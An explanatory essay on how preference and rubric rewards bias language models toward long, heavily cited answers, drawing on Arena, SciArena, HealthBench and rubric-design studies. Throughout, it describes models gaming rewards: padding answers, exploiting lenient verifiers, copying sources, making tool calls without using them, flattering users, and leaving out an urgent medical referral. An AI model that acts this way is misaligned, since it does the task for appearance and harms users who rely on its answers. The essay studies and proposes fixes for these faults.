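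New biases have kept turning up. In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. It added a term for each bias to the formula. Arena also shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's place. In one such table, an Anthropic model in fourth place could have been anywhere from third to tenth, so a single place is weak evidence of a model's true rank.

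Developers have kept using the text leaderboard. By November 22, 2026, it had 9.24 million votes on 427 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick 260th. New models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been added in the previous three months, and developers still test unreleased models on the site under codenames.

Taking part in a ranking doesn't prove that a company uses it to guide training. The clearest statement that a company wants to do so comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in an internal memo of December 2025. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Altman told staff "we should be at the top of things like LM arena" and called for better use of signals from users. Almost a year later, none of the top 15 models was OpenAI's. The leaderboard can't show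 whether the company tried and failed or lost interest.

(Surge's account of the memo needs some care. It presents the memo as part of what led to GPT-4o's flattery of users in the spring of 2025, but Altman wrote it more than half a year after that.)

The same reporting suggests that this kind of pressure doesn't require a public ranking. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes OpenAI as putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more ambitious research. According to passages excerpted by the blogger ziyunli, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on these choices did well with people but hardly improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. If Arena closed, a company with that many users could still collect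 the same kind of votes, and it would have the same commercial reason to win them.

### Length bias without a ranking

Competition can't be the source of the bias towards length. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained in 2020 learned to write longer summaries three years before Arena existed. The models that Singhal and colleagues trained also wrote longer answers, though they weren't competing on a leaderboard. AlpacaEval's designers had already seen the bias in human judgements before anyone was competing on their benchmark. A developer can only exploit a preference that judges already have, so a ranking by judges who didn't care about length would give nobody a reason to pad answers.

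Developers also don't have to compete for rankings. Goedecke recalls that for most of 2024 many people considered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models the best available, although they did poorly on Arena. Goedecke thinks this happened because people who are only comparing two answers can be swayed by length and emojis, whereas people trying to fix a program soon notice which model helps. This is one blogger's impression of what users thought, but if it is roughly right, a developer could attract users without a high rank, and the pressure to chase one is weaker than the view implies.

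Competition is a more convincing explanation of why the bias persists after people notice it. A research team that discovers its model is padding answers can change the reward and lose nothing. A developer on a public leaderboard that does the same may drop several places, so it has a reason to wait until the leaderboard changes the rules for everyone. The correction then depends on whoever runs the leaderboard. AlpacaEval and Arena both adopted corrections in 2024, after models had gained from the bias.

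If rankings drive the behaviour, developers should lose interest in length once it no longer improves a model's ranking, and look for something else that does. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 post on Arena's old site, offers slight evidence of this. It observes that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. The existing style control covered length and formatting but not emojis or tone, so Arena added controls for those. But developers might have made their models warmer anyway because users like it, so the observation alone doesn't show that they were responding to style control.

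## Whether careful expert judges still reward citation counts

If judges reward long, heavily cited answers because they have no time to check them, then judges who know the subject and do check should stop rewarding them. Citations are a good test of this because counting them is much quicker than checking them. A judge who opens the cited pages should care more about their content than their number.

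Search Arena collected votes from the public, while SciArena, a similar platform for questions about scientific papers, collected them from researchers. The public rewarded citation counts and the researchers didn't, which fits the explanation that people reward citation counts when they don't check the citations carefully. But this is only a rough test, because the two groups differed in much more than how carefully they read.

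### What the public rewarded

Miroyan and colleagues added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry formula and found a coefficient of 0.209. If two models are otherwise equal, the answer with more citations has a 55% chance of winning when the normalised difference in citations is one unit. Miroyan and colleagues don't say in the main text whether they controlled for length. If they didn't, some of the 0.209 may be due to length, because longer answers have more room for citations.

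More citations could also mean better support, so the team checked whether the cited pages backed up the claims. They took about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request, and paired each cited claim in the answers with its source page. A language model judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The team then put the number of each kind of citation into the formula. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no significant effect.

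Those two coefficients are too imprecise to show that voters valued supporting and irrelevant citations equally. With 800 votes, each has a standard error of at least about 0.07, so a supporting citation could be worth 0.2 more than an irrelevant one and the data might not reveal it. "Irrelevant" also covers some near misses, such as a loosely related page or a claim that goes slightly beyond its source, which a voter could overlook even after clicking. The data do support the conclusion that irrelevant citations helped an answer, whereas a careful reader would have marked it down for them.

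With the citation count held constant, voters slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disliked answers that cited Wikipedia. Each effect was under two percentage points of win rate. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when someone asks about the news.

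The team also had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time. So the voters weren't choosing at random, but an overall agreement rate can't show whether citations influenced the experts less.

### What researchers rewarded

The best evidence on experts comes from *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which 102 researchers chose between two answers with citations. The answers came from 23 models, and the researchers could open the sources.

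Hou and colleagues used a formula related to Bradley–Terry that also accounts for differences between models, subjects and types of question. When an answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase in its lead on citation variety raised the chance by 1.8 points, and on content that the other answer lacked, by 4.2 points. Length had no significant effect.

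On its face, this is just what the cost explanation predicts. But "more citations" has a narrow meaning here, because the analysis also includes variety, which it measures by entropy:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Four invented answers show how count and variety can come apart:

| Citations in the answer | Count | Variety |
|---|---|---|
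| Four papers, once each | 4 | 2.0 |
| Eight papers, once each | 8 | 3.0 |
| Eight papers, twice each | 16 | 3.0 |
| One paper seven times, another once | 8 | 0.5 |

The 3.5-point penalty is for adding citations while variety stays the same, as in going from the second answer to the third. Researchers may dislike seeing the same papers cited repeatedly. Citing a new paper usually raises both count and variety, so a fairer comparison with Search Arena adds the two effects.

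Hou and colleagues also had four open language models judge the same comparisons. These judges saw the answers in both orders but couldn't open any sources. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with the sum in the fourth column:

| Judge | More citations | More variety | Both | More length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | −3.5 | +1.8 | −1.8 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 | −2.1 | +7.5 | +5.4 | +10.1 |
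| Gemma 3 | +1.4 (not significant) | +5.2 | +6.6 | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 | −0.4 (not significant) | +6.2 | +5.7 | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic | −12.8 | +7.0 | −5.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |

These calculations are rough, since a new source won't usually raise count and variety by exactly one standard deviation each. Still, three of the four judges that couldn't check sources favoured answers with more sources by five to seven points, about as much as Search Arena's voters did. The researchers, who could check sources, slightly disfavoured such answers. The same three judges also strongly favoured longer answers. Telling all four judges to ignore length changed no more than about 3% of their decisions.

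Skywork-Critic is an exception to the pattern. It couldn't open sources either, yet it penalised extra citations heavily and ignored length. It is also the only one of the four that its developers trained specifically to judge answers. That training may have removed the bias, and perhaps overcorrected for citations. Since a judge can evidently stop rewarding citation counts without checking sources, the researchers' result is weaker evidence that checking removed their bias.

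### Experts who liked long answers

Hou and colleagues found 169 comparisons in a smaller dataset, ResearchQA, where PhD-level annotators had a clear preference. These annotators also seem to have disliked extra citations (−6.5 points, though the margin of error almost reaches zero) and liked variety (+11.7). But they strongly preferred longer answers, by 21.4 points for each standard deviation, which is about twice the effect of length on any of the LLM judges.

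So expertise doesn't reliably prevent a preference for longer answers. It's harder to say whether the preference was a mistake, because all 169 comparisons were between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them tended to write answers that were both longer and better, experts who chose for quality would appear to be choosing for length. The SciArena analysis avoids most of this problem by comparing many models and adjusting for how good each one is.

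The ResearchQA annotators looked at the citations closely enough to spot errors. In some answers, a numbered citation in the text had no entry in the reference list, or a listed reference was never cited in the text. Having more of these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points with the annotators but had no significant effect with any of the LLM judges.

Hou and colleagues then deliberately damaged some reference lists, without changing the text of the answers, to find out what the LLM judges would notice. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in the titles lowered an answer's score by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the links, so that titles led to the wrong pages, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. A wrong link is arguably the worst of these faults for a reader who wants to check a claim. The judges also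 penalised plausible but wrong years more than impossible future ones, which makes it doubtful that they were assessing whether the references were real.

### Why the public and the researchers may differ

The obvious difference is the judges. A researcher who sees "Wei et al. 2023" may know the paper and whether it belongs there. Most people know nothing about an unfamiliar website until they click the link.

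Search Arena and SciArena also differed in how models got their sources. Each model in Search Arena ran its own searches, so a longer list of sources could be a sign of more thorough research. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large allowance for search results and 57.6% with a medium one, and models with larger allowances generally cited more sources. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same retrieved papers, so an extra citation didn't mean that a model had found more. Even careful experts might therefore have rewarded citation counts in Search Arena, with some justification.

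The questions and statistics also differ. SciArena's users asked about methods, open problems and the state of a research field, while Search Arena's questions were much more varied. Hou and colleagues held variety and original content constant when estimating the effect of citation count.

Both analyses are correlational, as their authors acknowledge. It is also uncertain whether the researchers were careful. They could open the sources, but Hou and colleagues don't report how often they did, and warn that even experts can be lazy about judging citations.

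### An experiment that would decide it

Randomising the citations would separate most of these possibilities. An experimenter could collect several hundred questions, each with two competing answers, and prepare versions of every answer with two citations and with ten, keeping the text the same. The citations would support the text in some versions and be irrelevant in others. For each pair, a coin toss would decide which answer gets ten citations. Over many pairs, the answers with ten would on average be no better written, better researched or longer than the others, so any advantage must come from the citations.

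Members of the public and researchers would judge the same pairs of answers, with half of each group given three minutes per pair and the other half thirty. If lack of time causes the bias, adding ten irrelevant citations to an answer should make both groups more likely to prefer it at three minutes and less likely at thirty. If knowledge of the subject matters more, researchers should not favor the added citations even at three minutes. If the public still prefers answers with ten irrelevant citations when given half an hour to check them, that would be evidence against the lack-of-time explanation.

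The experiment is affordable. About 1,600 comparisons per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in win rates. At thirty minutes per comparison, the group of researchers given that much time would need 800 hours, which would cost $80,000 at $100 an hour. That is less than a fifth of the price of the preference-data contract in the earlier example. Ding and colleagues have already tested part of this question, but they measured trust instead of choices.

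### How research agents earn rewards for citations

Developers can decide what to reward before that experiment is done. The reward for research agents, which run a series of searches and then write a long answer with citations, often includes a separate part for citations. Developers can design that part to check whether the sources support the answer or only whether citations are present.

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, a paper from the freelancing company Upwork, use this reward for research questions:

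$$r = 0.7\,r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{citation}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{search}}$$

Each part runs from 0 to 1. For the first part, an LLM judge grades the answer against a rubric. The citation part gives 60% of its weight to whether the cited text supports each claim, as judged by an LLM, and 40% to whether the cited sources appeared in the agent's searches. The format part gives 0.5 for marking the final answer correctly, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for using a tool at least once. The search part rises with the number of tool calls and reaches its maximum at three.

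No part of this reward increases just because an answer has more citations, which is a real improvement on Search Arena's voters. But developers can switch off the support check, and the citation part then checks only that the sources came from a search. The next table compares three invented answers with the same rubric score and three tool calls each. Every claim in them needs a citation, and the figures show their combined reward from the last three parts.

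| Answer | Support check on | Support check off |
|---|---|---|
| No citations | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Real but irrelevant citations | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Citations that fully support every claim | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the check on, the agent earns 0.07 for adding irrelevant citations and another 0.06 for replacing them with good ones. With it off, the replacement earns nothing unless the rubric happens to reward it.

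The design comes from *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open research agent from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions. In its support check, an LLM judge grades whether the source for each cited claim supports it fully, partly or not at all, and whether the source is relevant. The check combines the two grades into one score per claim and averages the scores over the whole answer.

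Padding can raise the average, though the reward was meant to measure sourcing, because a claim that needs no citation gets full marks without one. If an answer makes four factual claims and its citations support only two, it scores 0.5. If the agent adds four statements too obvious to need a source, the score rises to 0.75. Shao and colleagues don't report that their agent did this.

They do mention another trick, copying text word for word from a source so that the citation is sure to support it. Their rubrics change during training, and a language model can add a criterion against copying when it detects the agent doing it.

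The support check also required so many calls to the LLM judge that it slowed training dramatically, so the team switched off the citation reward after 650 steps, when it no longer seemed to be helping. Citation performance later dropped, and the team switched the reward back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000. The agent therefore trained without a citation reward for 2,700 steps, about two thirds of the total. The team cut back on checking because it took too long, even though it used cheap AI judges, which were supposed to weaken the cost explanation.

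During reinforcement learning, the agent's citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose by 25 points and its citation recall by 20. Roughly, precision measures how many citations are relevant to their claims, and recall measures how many claims have the support they need. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the citation reward. When the team split one training run in two and kept the citation reward in only one branch, the two branches performed about equally well overall.

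A source can support a claim even though the agent never used it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) describes agents that learn to make tool calls without using the results, because their reward covers only the format of the calls and the correctness of the final answer. In the paper's remedy, the agent must state after each search whether the results were helpful and which ones it is relying on. The trainer then damages the evidence that the agent called helpful and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns the agent 0.6, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.88 earns it only 0.02, because its judgment evidently depended little on the evidence.

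Where a citation appears also matters, but a citation count gives a source for a drug dose the same credit as a source for a vague remark. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences most often, and did so 76% of the time when the other sentence was vaguely worded. The best of eleven language models matched people's choices 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

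### How often citations fail

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how well commercial models cite sources when given no instructions on how to cite. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. They downloaded the cited pages where they could. After confirming on samples that GPT-4o mini's grades agreed well with human annotators' grades, they used it to grade 761,495 citations.

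In 30.6% of cases, the sentence misrepresented the page it cited. Most of these weren't subtle distortions, because the page simply didn't contain what the model attributed to it. In 27.1% of cases, the source was the wrong kind for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other, and so did answers with many citations:

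| | Misrepresents the source | Unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Answers with 1–5 citations | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Answers with 20 or more | 28.2% | 31.7% |

A judge who prefers the answer with more citations would therefore get slightly more faithful citations to noticeably worse sources. Even the gain in faithfulness isn't dependable, since Perplexity's reasoning model cited half as many sources as its ordinary model and misrepresented them 18% of the time instead of 34%.

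More citations also mean more chances for one to be wrong. Claude Sonnet misrepresented the source in only 13% of its citations, but it averaged almost 13 citations per answer, and 63% of its answers contained at least one misrepresentation. Across all kinds of fault, 71% to 96% of answers had at least one bad citation, depending on the model.

Seo and colleagues consider their figures conservative, because forums often blocked the downloads and forum pages are probably worse sources than average. But an incomplete download can also make a genuine citation look invented, so the figures could be too high or too low. GPT-5 and the other models tested are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better.

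On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in at least 80% of citations. A labeler with three minutes would have seen that the answers agreed, but probably would not have caught the misrepresented sources.

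## Whether written grading criteria remove the bias

A labeler with three minutes to compare two answers can judge which is better by length. Length helps less in judging whether an answer tells a parent to take a baby to the emergency room, because the answer either does or doesn't. A rubric is a list of narrow questions like this one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives three reasons for moving from single scores to rubrics: people can read why an answer scored well, developers can choose which qualities to reward, and a model can revise the criteria during training.

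Developers still have to turn the verdicts into one number, and they usually add them up, as in the egg rubric. In symbols, with $w_k$ for the weight of criterion *k*, and $g_k$ equal to 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Features that an answer should avoid have negative weights.

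Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, which calls for urgent medical care. The rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the parent to get that care now. A short answer does so and names two warning signs, so it meets three criteria and earns 0.3. A long answer covers both warning signs, fluids, clothing, how to take a temperature and more, but never tells the parent to get urgent care. It meets seven criteria and earns 0.7. Even though the verifier graded both answers correctly, training will favour the long one, which could lead to the baby's death.

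The short answer would win if the referral had more than five times the weight of an ordinary criterion, or more than seven times if the long answer met all nine other criteria. To set that weight, whoever writes the rubric would have to guess how many easy criteria a policy might meet.

### Verifiers that give credit too easily

The sum also depends on the verdicts being right. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested how much the choice of verifier matters. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the trained model's answers against the same criteria. Looking only at criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit, the team counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models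 rejected it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Results also differed on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 even as its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrong credits when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

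The team also measured how often various verifiers agreed with the panel on the untrained model's answers:

| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credits per 100 criteria, medicine | Wrong credits per 100 criteria, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3 | 19.8 |
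| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1 | 31.0 |

At the start of training, 39% of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave for medical criteria were wrong, even though it wrongly credited only about 10 criteria in 100. The share was high because the untrained model's answers met only about 25 criteria in 100. If a verifier misses 7 of those and credits 10 others, it gives 28 credits, and 36% of them are wrong. The same calculation gives 18% for GPT-OSS-120B, which is in the range the team observed. It gives 43% for GPT-4o-mini in science, well short of the observed 63%, so it doesn't explain everything. Training can then raise the share, because a wrongly credited answer gets the same reward as one that meets the criterion.

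Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't say what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three kinds was nearly the same. In all three, an answer gets credit for touching on a subject, which favors longer answers because they touch on more subjects.

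Some of the credits counted as wrong under GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's mistakes. On a standard measure of agreement with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 out of 100, the panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel is therefore a good check on GPT-4o-mini, but it isn't clearly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B.

Developers use weak verifiers partly because they are cheap. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini, and $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical questions for five passes, with 16 answers to each question per pass, or about a million answers in all. If grading an answer takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, grading them all costs about $1,050 with GPT-4o-mini and $24,000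 with Claude Sonnet. The difference is serious for a university group, but it is a poor reason for a company that pays $500,000 for a batch of human labels to accept a verifier whose mistakes the policy will learn to exploit.

### What the criteria ask for

But better verification didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the original model. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

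Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the criteria mostly reward inclusion. Criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while only 8.6% went to criteria that require an answer to be correct or to leave something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share met in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

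The biggest gains were on the easiest criteria. Answers met 25.6% of the criteria for safety disclaimers before training and 60.4% afterwards. For specific factual statements, which carry about half of the total weight, the share rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. A model can add the same advice to see a doctor to every medical answer, but each factual statement requires different knowledge.

Some criteria explicitly require length and formatting. Yang and colleagues print the rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. One sentence would answer the question, but the rubric requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two names for the injury, each used at least twice. It also requires the answer to be brief, but a wordy answer can still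 meet almost all the other requirements.

This rubric comes from RubricHub, a large dataset of criteria written by language models, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used. In one test, they showed the untrained model the rubric along with each medical question. The panel then gave its answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric and at most 0.38 after training. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it was shown them. Training without showing it the rubric rewards it for guessing the criteria, and an answer that covers more ground is more likely to meet them.

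The comparison without a rubric is also biased, because the judges' instructions favored short answers. The factual score depended on the number of false claims, so a long answer scored lower than a short one with the same error rate. Judges also had to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. In the team's data, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but about the same share of their claims were false. The 78.4% therefore partly reflects the choice to penalize the number of errors rather than the error rate, though a reader may reasonably mind five errors more than two, whatever the length.

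### Paying for precision as well as coverage

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the rubrics omit important failures. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or wander off topic. If these omissions are the whole problem, adding the missing criteria should fix it.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried that and got little from it. They describe the usual rubric reward as recall, the share of wanted content that an answer includes, and argue that it lacks precision, the share of an answer's content that belongs there. Their reward, FORK, measures both. A language model splits the answer into sentences and matches each criterion to the sentences that help to meet it. Every criterion has one credit to divide equally among its sentences, so ten sentences that make the same point get a tenth each. Sentences with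 enough credit count as necessary. Precision *P* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and the reward combines it with recall *C*:

$$R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

With β at 1, precision and recall count equally. Suppose the short answer about the feverish baby has five sentences, all necessary and correct. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.3, so it scores 0.46. If only 9 of the long answer's 30 sentences are necessary and correct, its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 0.7, so it now scores slightly lower than the short answer, at 0.42.

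The team trained the same small model on the medical questions with several rewards, then had GPT-5.4 compare the resulting models with the untrained one. OnlineRubrics, an earlier method, adds criteria during training by comparing the model's latest answers with others.

| Reward | Criteria met | Precision | Length (characters) | Wins against untrained model | Wins on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
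| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Usual sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Sum plus two criteria, on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

Adding criteria helped on HealthBench, but the trained models still lost about four in five comparisons. Another version, which gave more weight to criteria that require an answer to leave something out, won only 6.3% of its comparisons.

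The effect of these qualities depends on how the reward uses them. A simpler version of FORK dropped the credit system and measured precision by asking the grader directly whether each sentence was necessary and correct. Its win rate was 44.0%, compared with 4.3% when the team added the same two qualities to the sum as criteria. Two more criteria have little effect in a list of about 26, whereas low precision in FORK lowers the whole reward however many criteria the answer meets.

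The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues took their instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, so the judge marked answers down for padding and false claims, the same faults FORK penalises. With instructions from a different paper, FORK's win rate on the medical questions rose from 68.0% to 84.8%. Another variant, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. FORK beat the untrained model under both sets of instructions, but its lead over other methods is much less certain.

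Gaps in the rubric also carry over to FORK. A sentence is necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion, so useful advice that no criterion mentions counts as padding, while the numbered list of anatomical factors counts as necessary. The reward gives no extra weight to the most important criterion. If the long answer about the baby is cut to nine necessary sentences and still omits the referral, its precision is 1 and its reward is 0.82, well above that of the short answer that tells the parent to see a doctor.

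### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the bias to adding up the scores on separate criteria, because a policy that misses the decision that matters can make up the lost points with easy material. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual summed reward and tested it on HealthBench. Its coverage, the score on criteria specific to each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness, the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

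One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of those criteria is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Before training, the team edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the edits changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, a smaller effect than that of a harmless paraphrase. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test changed it by 0.3 points. Training on this reward would therefore encourage a policy to name relevant items, with almost no incentive to keep the most important advice.

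The team's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which voids the group if the answer does something such as delay urgent care, whatever else the answer contains.

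The referral and the two warning signs for the baby could form one group, with the other seven criteria divided into groups of four and three. The short answer completes the first group and still scores 0.3. The long answer scores nothing if it misses a criterion in every group, so the short answer then scores higher. But if the five other criteria the long answer meets include the whole group of four, it gets 0.4 and again scores higher. Grouping makes it harder to compensate for a missing referral, but a policy can still do so by completing other groups.

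Grouping also changes what each criterion is worth. If criteria are met independently, raising the chance of meeting criterion *i* increases the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_{\text{group}}}{W_{\text{total}}} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the *W*s are weights and the product runs over the other criteria in the group. In the baby's first group, the weight share is 0.3. If the policy meets each of the other two criteria half the time, the referral is worth 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, less than the 0.1 it earns in a plain sum. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the referral is worth 0.24. A policy therefore gains most by finishing a group that it has nearly completed.

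The team changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training | Length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Usual sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 12,400 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, half the maximum length | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, one criterion on appropriateness added | 10,600 | 33.7 | 34.2 |
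| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, same criterion added | 9,200 | 35.3 | 43.1 |
| Sum, strong penalty for drift | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score, with no strict rule about meeting every criterion, also recovered about a third. Both results support the claim that adding up separate verdicts does harm.

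These results don't show that the rubrics were complete. Adding a single criterion to the ordinary sum, which required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered almost as much of the loss as grouping did. Combined with ProRubric, it recovered about 60%, so missing criteria and summing both seem to contribute to the loss. The criterion measures much the same thing as the physicians' criteria, as the researchers acknowledge, which gave it an advantage in this test. It also carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, which could explain why it helped more than the two criteria that Ryu and colleagues added, although the experiments differ in other ways too.

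The added criterion was about suiting the reader, but it also responded to richness and worked mostly as a penalty on extra material. The training judge marked it unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. That figure rose to 82% when the researchers added rubric terms to those answers, but only to 57% when they deleted each answer's key sentence.

Training on rubrics did less harm outside medicine. On a shared set of four appropriateness criteria, training with the usual sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Two AI judges comparing whole answers without a rubric preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue and the original in medicine. They split on science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna mostly preferred the original.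 The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, so the split reflects how heavily each judge weighed completeness.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues keep the same criteria and still sum the scores, but they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A policy that has learned to satisfy "well-organized" by putting the same bulleted summary in every answer then gets no reward for it on many steps.

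Two models scored the policy during training: its own verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In training without dropping, an 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the score from Claude fell by 21.5 points after its peak. Late in training, all of the model's science answers reached the maximum length.

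Dropping half of the criteria reduced the fall on ResearchQA to 16.4 points. Over the last third of training, it raised the average score Claude gave by 7.0 points on ResearchQA and by 2.0 on the harder part of HealthBench. Dropping 60% made the HealthBench score slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

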